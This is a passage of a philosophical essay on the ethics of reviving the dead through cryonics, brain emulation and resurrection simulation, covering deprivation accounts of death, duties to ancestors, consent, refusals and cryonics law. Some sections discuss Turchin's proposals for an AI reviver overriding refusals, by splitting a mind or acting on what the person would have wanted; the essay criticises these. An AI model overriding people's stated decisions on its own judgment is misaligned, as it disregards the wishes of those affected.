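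A law could enforce some of this, but a strict law might leave the woman dead. If it banned all service, the reviver would lose 10 by reviving her and probably wouldn't do it. If it capped service at half the full amount, the reviver would still gain 15, and she would have a life worth 50 instead of 20. Wertheimer makes the same argument for limiting what a monopoly rescuer can charge. Lawmakers would have to know roughly how much the reviver loses by reviving her, and the reviver would have a reason to exaggerate that loss.

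The true cost of revival can determine whether the reviver is exploiting the woman at all. Suppose reviving her cost 50 instead of 10. Her full service would then only just cover the cost, so the reviver would make nothing from her, and she would have the same hard life, worth 20. If she had enough to live on and was free to refuse, the reviver would be more like Rendall's poor couple than Kavka's couple.

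## How much good does revival do, and is it owed to the dead?

Even if a reviver asks too much of the woman in liquid nitrogen, it has given her something she prefers to staying dead. How much good it has done her depends on how bad her death was for her, which philosophers have debated since antiquity.

### What death took from her

Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because it is absent while we exist and we are absent once it comes. The opposing view is that death can harm the person who dies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) calls the harm thesis. Most of its defenders rely on the *deprivation account*, which says that death harms someone by depriving her of the good things she would have had if she had lived. *Death's Distinctive Harm* describes a consensus around this account, although philosophers still disagree about who suffers the harm and when.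 The victim need not feel anything to be harmed, just as a man is worse off if a lawyer steals an inheritance he never hears of.

The size of the harm is the difference between the life someone had and the life she would have had. Suppose the woman was 45 and would have lived another 40 good years without the cancer. Her death harmed her by depriving her of those years. If she would have spent them in agony, her death did not harm her.

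Revival changes this calculation. If she wakes after three centuries and then has her 40 good years, the cancer only postponed them. If somebody could wake her and chooses not to, they deprive her of a life, possibly a much longer one than the cancer took. A society that can repair her brain can probably also stop her from ageing, so she might miss a thousand years. The same would be true of a man who died contentedly at 95, even if few people thought his death was a tragedy.

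Philosophers disagree about how good such a long life would be. Thomas Nagel considered death an evil whenever it comes. Bernard Williams thought that nobody could keep their character and stay attached to life forever, so it is good that we are not immortal. But he agreed that premature death is a misfortune, so his argument limits how much revival could benefit the woman but doesn't rule out a benefit.

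Some of her loss is permanent even if she is revived. If she had a young daughter, she wanted to watch her grow up, and new friends and more interesting work will not make up for missing that. Even if the reviver can bring the daughter back too, the daughter may have died at 90, and her mother will still have missed her childhood.

An Epicurean can accept revival. If death is nothing to the woman, staying in the tank isn't bad for her, so there is no hurry to revive her. But once she is awake, she exists and can enjoy her life, and Epicurus's argument gives no reason to deny her that life.

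It also matters whether she counts as a patient or as a dead person, because people accept much stronger duties to patients. The Stanford entry distinguishes reviving something from restoring its life. A frozen embryo has stopped all activity but can resume it when warmed, so the entry counts it as alive. A creature that has lost this capacity is dead, and bringing it back would restore its life. The entry's example is a machine that takes a man apart into atoms, stores them and later reassembles them.

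The frozen woman falls between the embryo and the man in pieces. The structure of her brain may be intact, but warming it would not be enough to restart it. Cerullo (2016) argues in *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation* that chemical brain preservation should count as a life-saving medical procedure. If cryonics is one too, then waking her completes a treatment that others began, and a reviver that could wake her but never does is a little like a surgeon who abandons a patient already under anaesthetic. This argument does not cover a woman who died in 1880 and left only a few letters, because she is not a patient in any sense.

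Missing out on something good does not always give a person grounds for complaint. Someone who doesn't win the lottery misses out on a large benefit, but nobody has wronged her. Revival could likewise be an enormous benefit that no one owes to the dead.

### From one patient to everybody

*The case for cryonics* (Moen 2015) argues that cryonics can be a rational choice for people deciding what should happen to their own bodies. It claims that cryonics has a small but non-negligible chance of being technically feasible, given what we know about death and the effects of cold on tissue and what we can expect of future nanorobots. Even a small chance can be enough, because death is certain and irreversible after burial or cremation. The argument also depends on how large the benefit would be, and BioEdge's *The Ice Age cometh* quotes Moen as calling the potential value "very big". For example,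 a 2 percent chance of 500 more years gives an average of ten more years, and many patients accept harsh chemotherapy for less.

Unlike Moen's readers, a reviver already has the machines, so the chance of success is no longer small, while the value of a successful revival is the same. Moen's reasoning therefore supports waking the woman more strongly than it supported freezing her, provided that the extra years would be good.

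In *Cryonics for all?*, Thau (2020) asks why only people who can afford cryonics should have it, and whether governments should pay for it, encourage it or even require it.

1. A policy with a chance of benefiting people is good if it violates no moral constraint and does not cause too much harm.
2. If governments promote cryonics, more people will enter storage.
3. People in storage have some chance of living again.
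4. Their extended lives would be worth living, and so would benefit them.
5. Promoting cryonics violates no moral constraint.
6. It does not cause too much harm.
7. Promoting cryonics is therefore good.

The first premise is hard to reject, since most people already support vaccination campaigns on much the same grounds. The second is nearly obvious for a policy that covers the cost. The surveys of neuroscientists and doctors partly support the third, at least for brains in excellent condition.

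The fourth premise sets a fairly low bar, since the woman's second life doesn't have to be as good as her first or as her new neighbours' lives. A society able to repair her brain could presumably also cure her cancer and relieve her pain. Thau thinks the most serious challenge to the argument is that revivers might make people suffer. But the premise can fail even if the revivers are kind, because she might wake among strangers whose language she doesn't speak and never stop missing her family. Still, there is some reason for optimism, since many people who have lost their homes and relatives in a war go on to build lives they are glad to have.

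One objection to the fifth premise is that some of these policies would violate people's autonomy, but Thau argues that autonomy favours them. This is easy to see for a subsidy, because it gives people an option they could not otherwise afford, and someone who lives again can make choices that a dead person cannot. But if a state forces preservation on someone who wants to be buried, it seems to override her choice.

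Thau also considers objections based on cost and population, which bear on the sixth premise, and judges that neither is decisive. About three million Americans die each year. Storing all their brains at a 2015 price of $80,000 each would cost about $240 billion a year, roughly a twentieth of US health care spending. The price would probably fall considerably if so many people used the service.

However, the same money could do a lot of good elsewhere. Gooen (2015) asked *Is there a hedonistic utilitarian case for Cryonics?* on an online forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. One contributor compared cryonics with the Against Malaria Foundation, which was then thought to prevent a death for about $2,500, or less than $100 for each extra year of life. Preserving one brain costs as much as preventing 32 deaths from malaria. To be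 equally good value, preservation would need to offer something like a 10 percent chance of 8,000 more years of life. That is not absurd if the reviver has ended ageing, but a speculative estimate deserves less trust than one based on the distribution of thousands of bed nets. The comparison doesn't affect Thau's first premise, because a policy can be good without being the best use of the money.

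Another contributor said they had never met anyone who both defended cryonics as charity and paid for somebody else's storage rather than their own. A reply pointed out that the cryonics community had recently paid for at least one person, Kim Suozzi. The remark is a fair reason to be suspicious of people who make the charity argument, but it has no bearing on whether they are right.

### A debt to the ancestors

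Beneficence gives a reviver the same kind of reason to help the dead as to help anyone else. Fedorov thought the living had a more particular duty to the dead. *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons* (Chepurin and Dubilet, 2023) traces his thinking to the droughts and famines of the late nineteenth century, which colonial rule and capitalism made far deadlier. Fedorov wanted humanity to study nature as a force that brings death, and to learn to overcome it. Although he was an Orthodox Christian, he thought people had to resurrect the dead themselves, by material means, rather than simply wait for God to do it. He called this humanity's *common task*.

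Fedorov bases the duty to revive the dead on kinship. In a passage in *Nikolai Fyodorov on Resurrection*, he wants each person to see himself as a son of all the dead fathers, not as "a vagrant in the crowd", and to recognise what he owes them. He disliked the idea of progress because it lets each generation judge earlier ones and enjoy what they suffered for, which he called generational egoism. He considered the inequality between the living and the dead more basic than the one between rich and poor, and expected poverty to last as long as death did.

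Such a debt is most plausible when the dead gave something up for the living. If a mother starved so that her son could eat, and he could later bring her back without giving up much himself, refusing would be shamefully ungrateful. Most ancestors made no such sacrifice for people living three centuries later. Many of them would also decline a second life if it ruined their descendants, since they wanted their families to do well. An AI has no dead fathers in Fedorov's sense, so at most it could carry out the duty on behalf of people who have them.

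Turchin extends Fedorov's duty from one person to everybody. If the reviver brought back only one woman, she would be lonely, and she would have the same obligation to her own parents and other dead relatives, who would have it to theirs. Turchin concludes by induction that everyone who has ever lived should come back, possibly including animals.

The chain quickly reaches nearly everyone. The woman has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents. Thirty generations back, around the year 1200, her family tree has more than a billion places. That is more than twice the number of people then alive, which means many of her ancestors must fill several places each. The chain also reaches people who died childless, because their parents would miss them.

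But some links are weaker than others. The woman might want her mother back more than almost anything, while a farmer from 1200 is a stranger to her, even if he appears thirty times in her family tree. She may also want some relatives to stay dead, such as a father who beat her. Her loneliness is a good reason to revive the people she loved, and once they are awake they will ask for others. But this leads to reviving all of humanity only if each new person's wishes create a new obligation, however many people the reviver has already brought back. If it owes the woman only company, it could stop after a few dozen people.

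### Second lives for those whose first were bad

Some supporters of revival most want to help people whose first lives were short or wretched. On the deprivation account, a girl who died of diphtheria at four lost far more by dying than most people do. A second life could not erase the first for a man who spent his whole life as a slave, but it could make his existence as a whole worth having. If his first life was worth −20 to him and his second is worth 60, his total is 40. Anyone who thinks the worst-off should come first would revive both before a woman who had 45 decent years.

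Righting a wrong usually means that the wrongdoer makes up for the victim's loss. Nobody wronged the girl with diphtheria, so reviving her would be a kindness, not compensation. The slaveholder wronged the slave, but the slaveholder is dead too, and a reviver centuries later had no part in the wrong. The claim to compensation is strongest against an institution that has survived. If a state executed an innocent man and still exists when revival becomes possible, it owes him much more than a posthumous pardon.

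Compensation also has to reach the victim. If few records of a person survive, a reviver might create thousands of near-copies, hoping that one is close enough to the original. Most of the new lives would then go to people who only seem to remember the victim's life. A resurrection simulation has a worse problem, because it would make the slave relive his suffering before compensating him for it.

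### Why not create new people instead?

The main objection to reviving the dead is the utilitarian one that creating new, better-adapted people would do more good. In Turchin's version, a resurrection simulation would also use a lot of resources, and the revived would need expensive rehabilitation. A contributor to Gooen's discussion makes the same point about cryonics. A society that can revive people can probably also have as many inhabitants as its resources allow, so reviving someone will usually mean not creating someone else. Cryonics therefore changes who exists but not how many people do.

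Suppose the reviver can either revive the woman, whose life would be worth 60 to her, or use the same resources to create two new people whose lives would be worth 50 each. On the total view, it should create the new people, because 100 is more than 60. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for some particular person. The woman gains 60 by waking, and nobody loses anything if the two new people never exist, so the reviver should wake her.

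This answer assumes that the revived mind is the woman who died. If it is a new person, the reviver is choosing between creating one person and creating two, and neither choice is better for anyone in particular. Person-affecting views then give no reason to prefer the revival, and they face the non-identity problem.

Person-affecting views also differ about whose interests count. If only people who are alive now matter, the woman counts only if she is still a patient. If everyone who has ever lived matters, so does the woman who left a few letters in 1880, provided the reviver can really bring her back. Many people would take a middle position, in which new lives have some value but benefits to existing people weigh more. With these numbers, the reviver should choose the woman if a benefit to her weighs more than five-thirds as much as the same benefit to new people.

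The total view doesn't always count against revival. If reviving her takes no more resources than creating one new person, reviving her is better on this view, by 60 to 50. It is also better if the society has chosen to stay well below the number of people it could support, because she then takes nobody's place. The objection is strongest against a reviver that already supports as many people as it can.

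Similar questions arise about living much longer without dying first. *Is death bad?* (2018) says much longer lives would very likely reduce the birth rate sharply, partly because someone who lives five times as long probably won't want five times as many children. Over a thousand years, a settlement with room for 100 people could house either 1,250 people who live to 80 or 100 people who live to 1,000. Both options contain 100,000 years of life, so on the total view the choice depends on how good the average year is. A contributor to Gooen's discussion argued that people with longer lives would have better years, because fear of death makes people unhappy and discourages them from investing in their own futures and their communities. But with the shorter lives, 1,250 people would experience childhood and first love, rather than 100.

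Preference utilitarians, who want to satisfy as many preferences as possible, have another reason to favour the long lives. Most people strongly want not to die, and the settlement of short lives frustrates that wish 1,250 times instead of 100. The same reasoning favours reviving the woman if her wish to go on living still counts after her death.

Turchin answers the objection by pointing out that nobody applies its logic to the living. It would be much cheaper to create embryos and pay surrogate mothers than to look after disabled and terminally ill people, but society cares for them anyway. He explains this mainly by the strong bonds between parents, children, spouses and friends.

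A defender of the total view can accept the example and still favour new people over the dead. If hospitals let patients die in order to replace them, families would grieve and everyone else would live in fear of falling ill. That misery makes the practice wrong on the total view as well. A society three centuries from now would cause hardly any such misery by leaving the woman in her tank, because the people who loved her would be dead.

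We can test Turchin's reply with a case that involves no grief or fear. Suppose a hermit lies unconscious in hospital. Nobody knows him, nobody will ever hear what happened to him, and the money for his treatment could instead create two happy people. Most of us would still treat him. He is a person with a life to lose, and that seems to be reason enough.

Now suppose the hermit's heart stopped fifty years ago and his brain is in good condition in liquid nitrogen. If he would recover as fully as the man in the hospital bed, it is hard to say why he should matter less. But if all that remains of him is a diary, reviving him looks much more like making a new person, and the feeling that he has first claim on the money mostly disappears. Turchin's reply therefore works well for well-preserved cryonics patients, but much less well for most of the people in his simulation, whom the AI would have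 to rebuild from scraps of information.

Health services put existing patients first only up to a certain cost. They refuse some drugs that cost too much for the time they add to a patient's life, and several pay for fertility treatment out of the same budget. The fertility treatment is mostly for the parents' sake, but these choices still show that a duty to save people can have a limit, and revival might be expensive enough to exceed it.

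### Refugees from another time

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that future people would bother to revive the dead. In a 2018 blog post about a start-up that wanted to preserve brains for later uploading, he discusses Ötzi, a man found in 1991 in a melting glacier in Italy, near the Austrian border, more than 5,000 years after his death. Brooks is sure that we would have revived Ötzi if we had known how. Ötzi could have told us about his world, and Italy would gladly have supported him for the rest of his life, even though he would probably never have paid any tax. But if 10,000 frozen men had been found, Brooks thinks we might have simply buried many of them.

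Brooks doubts that a richer society will be more generous, because we are already far richer than the Elizabethans. A working-class person in Europe or the United States today lives longer, eats better and is better educated than the well-off were in the late sixteenth century. Yet these societies tell living refugees to get in line, and complain that refugees lack skills and do not understand the culture. Brooks expects people from the past to get the same reception, apart from the famous and those whose parents, children or spouses are still around to pay.

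This is a plausible prediction of how people will behave. But the comparison with refugees is a reason why they should help the dead. When a rich country turns away a family fleeing a war, few people conclude that the family had no claim to help. Like refugees, the revived would have lost their homes and have no way back.

David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering, suggests in Immortalists Magazine's *The Case For Cryothanasia* (2022) that our descendants may regard the Darwinian creatures they came from as "sentient malware". He adds that this dark view is his own. Evolution shaped human minds to reproduce, whether or not they were happy, so a faithful copy of a human mind would have the same capacity for misery.

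Pearce concludes that people should be preserved as well as possible, although his remark sounds like an argument against revival. Good preservation keeps later generations' options open and makes death somewhat less distressing for people alive now. He leaves it to the revivers to decide whether to wake anyone and how much to repair or improve them. He intends to undergo cryothanasia himself, which means being preserved before a natural death, while his mind is still in good order.

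Leaving the decision to better-informed people makes sense, as long as they will also be well-meaning. Pearce's worry is less serious if a reviver can repair minds as well as bodies. Doctors already treat depression and chronic pain, and few people think this turns the patient into someone else.

### Would she be owed a good life too?

If the reason for reviving the woman is that it would be good for her, a reviver that wakes her into misery has not acted on that reason, but this doesn't settle how much it has to provide. She has no home or family to go back to, and she knows less about the world around her than a local ten-year-old. Her reviver is therefore more like a captain who picks up a castaway in mid-ocean than someone who pulls a drowning man out of a river. The drowning man's rescuer can usually leave him on the bank because he has a home and a family, but the captain has not finished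 the rescue if he leaves the castaway on a bare rock.

A duty to revive her would therefore include giving her what she needs to live decently. She would need treatment for the disease that killed her, lessons in the language, company, and an income until she can earn one, or permanently if nobody works for a living. If Velleman is right about parents, a reviver with no duty to wake her would take on the same obligations by choosing to wake her. But she could not expect a better life than other people in that society have.

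Money the reviver spends caring for one person can't be spent waking another. Suppose it has 1,000 to spend, and it costs 10 to wake someone and another 40 to look after her properly. It can wake 100 people and leave them to manage as best they can, with lives worth 20 each, or wake 20 people and look after them, with lives worth 60 each. The first choice produces total welfare of 2,000 and the second 1,200, so on the total view the reviver should wake all 100 and abandon them. Anyone who thinks the reviver must look after the people it wakes has to accept that it will wake fewer of them.

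With refugees or hospital patients this would be a terrible choice, because the people left out would go on suffering. The dead in storage do not suffer, and a wait of fifty years makes almost no difference to them. The reviver can wake 20 people, help them settle in, and come back for the next 20 when it has the means. A duty to revive is therefore much less demanding than it first appears, because the reviver can usually fulfil it later. But waiting is harmless only if the tanks stay cold and the reviver eventually comes back. If it keeps finding better uses for the money, the last 80 people lose as much as if it had decided at the start never to wake them.

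## What can the dead agree to, and can their conditions be enforced?

Only a tiny share of the dead asked to be revived, and even some people in cryonic storage had no say in it. *Dying to Live* (Buben, 2023) mentions a family who preserved their young daughter after she died of brain cancer. A few other people made clear that they wanted to stay dead. The rest, perhaps a hundred billion people, never considered the question, and for most of human history people could not have considered it.

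### How much does a signature cover?

The woman in liquid nitrogen signed a form, but such forms promise less than one might expect. In the American Cryonics Society's *Consent for Cryopreservation*, the member hands over their remains and authorises an experimental procedure of preservation and care. Revival appears only as a hope that science will one day permit the restoration of their "life, identity, and health".

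The woman agreed to storage in the hope of being revived, so her signature plausibly covers an honest attempt to restore her. A patient who consents to an operation accepts that it may go wrong, but she does not agree to let the surgeon use her for something else while she is asleep. Similarly, the woman has not agreed to painful research or to work for the reviver. It is harder to tell whether she agreed to emulation. Merkle expects some cryonics patients to refuse a scan that destroys the brain, even if nothing else could revive them. Others might be glad to come back as software if that technology arrived first. If she stated no preference, the reviver has to guess which she would have chosen.

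The woman who agreed to be revived knew almost nothing about the world she would wake in. Her consent still matters, since nineteenth-century emigrants also knew little about the countries they sailed to, and patients volunteer for the first trials of new drugs. But emigrants could sail home and trial patients can drop out, while she cannot change her mind for three hundred years, and by then much of what she was told may be false. Her signature is therefore a good reason to wake her, but a poor reason to do anything to her afterwards, because the reviver can then ask her.

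Suppose she had also written that she would rather work for ten years than stay dead. If valid consent can make hard terms permissible, her statement might make it permissible to wake her on those terms, but not to hold her to them by force. English and American courts generally refuse to make anyone carry out a contract of personal service, though they may award damages, and no free country enforces an agreement to become a slave. People are bad at predicting how such a bargain will feel once they are living under it, and she would have agreed to hers three centuries in advance.

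### Testing revival without reviving anyone

If the revived mind is a new person, someone else consented to the revival. Merkle considers this possibility in his plan for Alcor, which would need to know that its method works on humans before reviving its patients. He thinks it would be unethical to test the method by preserving and reviving a volunteer, because a botched revival might create a new person who, unlike the volunteer, has not consented. He also thinks society would have to approve what amounts to a new way of creating human life.

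He proposes a test that stops short of revival.

1. A terminally ill volunteer gives informed consent, and doctors put tiny robots into the brain to record its nerve impulses.
2. A computer uses the recordings to build an emulation, which the team runs only if the volunteer asked for that.
3. After the volunteer's legal death, the team preserves the brain by the same imperfect methods that Alcor used on its present patients.
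4. The team carries out the low-temperature stages of the revival method, scans the brain and builds a second emulation from the scan. Nobody switches this one on.
5. A computer compares the two emulations. If they differ by 3 percent, the method has a "revival fidelity" of 97 percent.

The team would test the rewarming on separate cubes of tissue one millimetre across, which are too small to feel anything. Merkle argues that comparing two emulations hurts no one if neither is run, because an emulation nobody runs is only data.

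The plan avoids one problem of consent but not all of them. The first step works only if somebody has already shown that recordings can produce a healthy emulation, which Merkle would show by running emulations of healthy volunteers. If an emulation failed within seconds or minutes, the team could erase it, provided the volunteer had agreed beforehand. If it failed over weeks or months, the team would store it until someone could treat it. But the volunteer's agreement is not the emulation's, and Merkle ruled out a test revival for that reason.

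Merkle also accepts that Alcor may have to revive a patient at a fidelity well below 100 percent if years of work bring no further improvement. He expects the result to be a healthy patient with some amnesia. At a low enough fidelity, however, the one who wakes might be a new person who never agreed to anything. Merkle could reply that a revival, unlike a test, is done for the patient's sake, and that doctors take risks to save a dying patient that they would never take with a research subject.

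Another of Merkle's principles is to store a copy of all the information that makes up a patient's personality before attempting anything risky, if that is lawful and ethical. This would protect the woman from a failed repair. But anyone who obtained the copy could run it, so she might reasonably want a say in who keeps it and for how long.

### People who never considered it

Doctors treat an unconscious accident victim without asking him because he may die if they wait, they know of no refusal, and nearly everybody in his position would want treatment. Some supporters of cryonics apply the same reasoning to people in storage. *Is Cryonics an Ethical Means of Life Extension?* (Cron, 2014) quotes the argument that abandoning an unconscious person who can still be saved is wrong, which is why ambulances take people to hospital.

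The comparison with accident victims works fairly well for someone who died suddenly with an intact brain and whom relatives preserved, but much less well for a farmer who died in 1880. Doctors have good evidence of what accident victims want because they have saved many, and most were grateful. Those patients also went back to their homes and families. Nobody knows how the farmer would feel about waking up four hundred years later, and he has no relatives there to say what he was like.

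An emergency doctor also does only what cannot wait, and leaves other decisions to the patient. The farmer's revival could wait another century, but waiting would not help the reviver find out what he wants, because it can ask him only by waking him. Before waking him, it has to decide what kind of body and surroundings he will have, and how to fill the gaps in his memory.

Some countries presume that the dead consented to organ donation. Since 2020, the law in England has treated most adults as willing to donate unless they have said otherwise. But the government told people about the change and gave them a register on which to refuse, whereas the farmer had no register for refusing revival. He may have expected to meet his family again in heaven, which suggests that he wanted another life, though he expected it to come from God rather than a computer.

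A careful reviver could gather the missing evidence by starting with people who had asked for revival, then waking a few who had never considered it, each with a way to return to storage or die. If 95 of the first 100 farmers who had never considered revival were glad to be awake, the reviver would have a decent reason to presume the next one would be too. If half of them asked to go back, it should stop. The first farmers would still bear a risk they had not accepted.

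### People who said no

Some people don't want to come back because they are tired of life, want to rest beside a husband or wife, or fear what a reviver might do to them. Someone may also think that she could only be made happy in the future by being turned into somebody else, and would rather the effort went into raising a child. People can have these reasons without being ill or confused.

Whether a reviver wrongs the dead by ignoring their refusal depends partly on whether they have *posthumous interests*, which other people can advance or damage after a person's death. Suppose a man spends his life building up a nature reserve, and his heirs turn it into a car park after he dies. They seem to have wronged him. The philosopher Ernest Partridge, quoted in *Cryopreservation and current legal problems* (Mullock and Romanis, 2023), objects that when the damage occurs there is nobody left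 to harm. The usual reply, which George Pitcher developed, is that the heirs harm the man who was once alive, because they make it true that he was working for nothing.

Partridge's objection that no one exists when the damage occurs does not apply to unwanted revival if the revived mind is the person who refused. She exists at that point and remembers refusing. The objection is more useful to an agent that ignores a request for revival, because the person who asked is never revived and so cannot complain.

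Mullock and Romanis do not think we can say that ignoring dead people's wishes harms them, but they think we should respect those wishes anyway because ignoring them is bad for the living. That is a good reason to honor refusals of revival. A woman who is afraid of being revived can die more peacefully if she trusts later generations to leave her alone.

Supporters of reviving everyone have argued online that a person's refusal to be revived should not settle the matter. They say that she could not have known what the future would offer, and that paramedics try to save people who have attempted suicide. They conclude that the reviver should wake her and ask again, since she could still choose to die. Some add that nobody chooses death without a mental illness, which future psychiatry could cure. Opponents reply that if the reviver gives her a will to live that she lacked, it has either made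 a slightly different person or controlled her mind. They compare this to reviving someone unchanged except that she now loves a dictator.

English law has a sensible rule for a similar problem with living patients. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a valid advance refusal of treatment binds doctors once the patient can no longer decide for herself, unless there are reasonable grounds to think that unforeseen circumstances have arisen that would have changed her decision. If the woman refused revival because she expected to wake up old and in pain, a cure for both would be such a circumstance. If she refused because she thought her life was complete, better medicine would be irrelevant. A reviver that always treated progress as a reason to ask again could wake her every hundred years to repeat the question.

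### Is it safer to preserve everyone?

Thau argues that even compulsory preservation could be "autonomy-enhancing" because it leaves more choices open to people who did not want it. Someone who is revived and dislikes her new life can still choose to die, whereas cremation would have permanently ruled out the choice to live.

Thau's argument depends entirely on the woman being guaranteed a way to end her life after revival. Buben notes that nearly all transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, support individual freedom in medical decisions, so they would be unlikely to oppose assisted dying. If they were in charge of revival, the woman could probably choose to die. But many states today forbid assisted dying, and a company that profits from keeping her alive would have a reason to refuse. A state that made preservation compulsory in 2030 could not guarantee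 what a reviver would allow in 2330. Without that guarantee, Thau's argument favors cremation, because it is the only choice that rules out a life she cannot end.

Even a guaranteed option to die again would not restore everyone to their earlier position. A devout Catholic who wanted an ordinary burial may believe suicide is a grave sin, so if the reviver wakes him, he can be dead again only by doing something he thinks is forbidden. Others who had been content to stay dead would be frightened to take their own lives. Thau's argument is much stronger for people who never expressed a view than for those who refused revival.

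### Turchin's two answers to a refusal

Turchin leaves some room for refusal. In his resurrection simulation, the AI could replace people who did not want to be simulated with extras whenever they appear in other people's lives. This is easy for a shopkeeper whom others met twice, but if a mother refused, an extra would have to raise her children. A crude extra would give the children the wrong childhood, while a very accurate one might be conscious, in which case the AI would have simulated her despite her refusal.

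Turchin proposes splitting the mind of someone who does not want to live and switching off the part that wants to disappear. The proposal has some appeal because each part gets what it wants, but it assumes that a mind consists of parts with their own goals, that the AI can separate them cleanly, and that the surviving part is still the same person.

Even if all that is true, the proposal does not respect her decision. Someone making a difficult decision usually has reasons on both sides and weighs them. A man who leaves a bad marriage may still partly want to stay, but removing the part of him that wanted to leave would not respect his choice. An AI with this technique could get any answer it liked from almost anyone, because most people have some inclination towards most things. Treating depression at her request is different, because she decides which part of herself to remove.

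Turchin's other proposal would override some refusals for the person's own protection. He assumes that many AIs exist in different branches of the universe, that some are hostile, and that only the friendly ones would honour a refusal. Suppose 90 friendly AIs and 10 hostile ones would each revive the woman. If she does not refuse, hostile AIs control a tenth of her revived selves. If she refuses, only the hostile AIs revive her, so they control all of them. Turchin concludes that someone who refuses because she fears hostile AIs only makes her prospects worse, and that a friendly AI should therefore do what she would have wanted if she had understood this.

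But ten hostile AIs revive her in both cases. Refusing raises the share of her revivals that are carried out by hostile AIs, but it creates no additional victims. As in Turchin's plan to rescue tortured minds by copying them, the share matters to her only if all the copies are her. The argument also assumes that hostile AIs can revive her and want to, and that she refused because she feared them, so it doesn't apply to someone who refused because she thought one life was enough.

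A reviver can respect a person by acting on what she would have wanted if she had known more. A doctor might do the same for an unconscious patient who had refused an operation because of a false rumour. But the doctor needs to know why the patient refused, and the reviver may have only a signed refusal. A hostile AI could also claim, as an excuse, that others would treat the revived person worse. Someone who has heard Turchin's argument can at least write down that she considered it and still refuses, which would leave a friendly AI little excuse for reviving her.

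### Putting conditions in writing

A *revival directive* sets out whether, when and how someone may be brought back. Merkle mentions that an organisation called LifePact drafted one, along with a list of preferences, and suggests that Alcor ask its members what they want before they are preserved. Alcor has a form for this. In a discussion under the LessWrong post *Cryonics companies should let people make conditions for reawakening*, one member describes about ten pages of questions, including whether uploading was acceptable and how many other people should have been revived first, with space for further conditions.

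The writer of the post wanted a guarantee of being allowed to die. Alcor and another company, the Cryonics Institute, had answered that a bad or apathetic world would not bother to revive anyone. But the writer feared a well-meaning world, after a childhood in which well-meaning adults had controlled almost every hour. Neither company would agree to the condition. An Alcor representative later explained that most members submit a Statement of Revival Preferences, but that Alcor cannot guarantee that anyone will follow it.

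This is at least honest, since Alcor does not know whether it will still exist or what the law will be. Some conditions would be easier to keep than others. A future company could easily check whether a directive forbids destructive scanning or sets a date after which the person would rather stay dead. The condition "only if the world is good" would leave the decision to whoever was in charge. One person can prudently ask that a hundred others go first, but if every member did, nobody could be revived.

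Other people want their remains destroyed if things go badly. Another participant in the discussion knew people who wanted to be thawed under certain conditions, for example if AI had progressed in a way they feared or if their family had not been preserved. As the participant remembered it, Alcor said it could not do this. Its reluctance is understandable, because it exists to keep people preserved, and thawing a patient over a false alarm would end their only chance of living again.

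### What the law enforces now

In England and Wales, a person in storage is legally dead. Mullock and Romanis point out that doctors test for brain-stem function, and a preserved brain has none. The person's instructions about their body are not binding. Their executor decides what happens to it. If they left no will, their closest relatives decide, starting with their spouse. In a dispute, the court usually chooses who will decide, though judges tend to give weight to what the dead person consistently wanted. France allows only burial or cremation.

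The one English case, *Re JS* (2016), concerned a 14-year-old girl with terminal cancer who wanted to be cryonically preserved. Her estranged father objected, and the judge gave her mother the sole right to decide. On the BMJ medical ethics blog, the lawyer Nils Hoppe agreed with the decision, although he regarded the cryonics industry's promises as quackery. He noted that the ruling did not settle what happens to people in storage if someone learns to revive them.

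American law lets people donate their bodies, which strengthens a cryonics company's legal position. Alcor's *Authorization of Anatomical Donation* grants the organisation "full and complete control" over the remains and lets it spend money from the member's fund on defending that control in court. One man signed such a donation, but his brother and sister buried him. In 2010 an Iowa appeals court ordered them to let Alcor dig him up. Evidence of a person's wishes can be much weaker than a signed form. When the baseball player Ted Williams died in 2002, two of his children produced a small handwritten note saying that he wanted to be preserved. His eldest daughter said he had wanted cremation, but she dropped her case after the family settled a dispute about money.

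These rules help the company obtain the woman's body but do little to control what it does next. Alcor's *Cryopreservation Terms and Conditions* call her "Human Remains" and refer to a membership agreement that Alcor may modify from time to time. Its *Cryopreservation Agreement Addendum* lets a member choose to have her whole body preserved, but Alcor may later keep only the head, at its "sole and absolute discretion", if it judges in good faith that this is necessary. Its *Membership Terms and Conditions* give members no vote and no right to sue on the organisation's behalf. These forms may have changed, but any company that has to look after someone for centuries will want similar freedom.

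If a cryonics company breaks its promises, the remedies are weak. Laurence Pilegram paid Alcor to preserve his whole body, however damaged. After he died in 2015, Alcor took only his head. The rest was cremated, and his son received the ashes by post. Mullock and Romanis think an English court could award his estate a partial or full refund, but could not order anyone to preserve a cremated body. The estate might also claim for the lost chance of revival. In a 1911 case, an actress won damages because a theatre manager had deprived her of a 12 in 50 chance of a prize. But revival is so speculative that a court would probably award only a token sum, so companies face almost no legal risk. That could change if revival became routine, because a judge could then estimate the value of the lost chance.

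Many contracts promise storage for a hundred years but expressly do not promise revival. If revival became possible, a court might decide that the company had implicitly agreed to try. Without such a ruling, Mullock and Romanis warn, the company could hold its patients for ransom. Somebody would also have to sue on the woman's behalf, but her estate would normally have ceased to exist once her heirs received the property.

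The company might own her. English law does not normally treat a corpse as property, but it makes an exception for remains that someone has changed by work and skill. The exception comes from a 1908 Australian dispute over a preserved two-headed foetus. Cryonic preservation arguably qualifies, and owners can usually destroy their property. Another precedent suggests that her executor would own her instead. When a hospital let several cancer patients' stored sperm spoil, the Court of Appeal treated the men as the owners of the sperm.

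None of these cases settles her status after she wakes. A woman in a repaired body would be a living human being, and courts would presumably recognise her as one even if a registry still listed her as dead. An emulation might have to argue in court that it was a person. Waglawala (2025), in *From autonomy to automatons*, fears that a revived person could resemble an automaton, with no power to act for herself. That would fairly describe her legal position if the law continued to treat her as property.

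A trust is probably the strongest instrument available today, because trustees must follow its terms and a court can remove them if they don't. Alcor keeps money for its patients' care in a trust, whose board may spend some of the surplus income on research into repair and revival. Alcor judges when revival has become possible. The woman could also set up her own trust that pays a reviver only if the reviver meets her conditions. English law ends most private trusts after 125 years, but some American states, including South Dakota, set no limit.

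Fight Aging!'s *To Die in Order to Live* argues that revival trusts are unlikely to work. It says nobody has ever managed to direct their finances for long after death, because everyone else has an incentive to work against them. Rich people in medieval England set up something similar, leaving land to pay priests to pray for their souls, often forever. In 1547 Parliament decided the prayers were superstition and gave the endowments to the Crown.

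### An agent that can ignore the law

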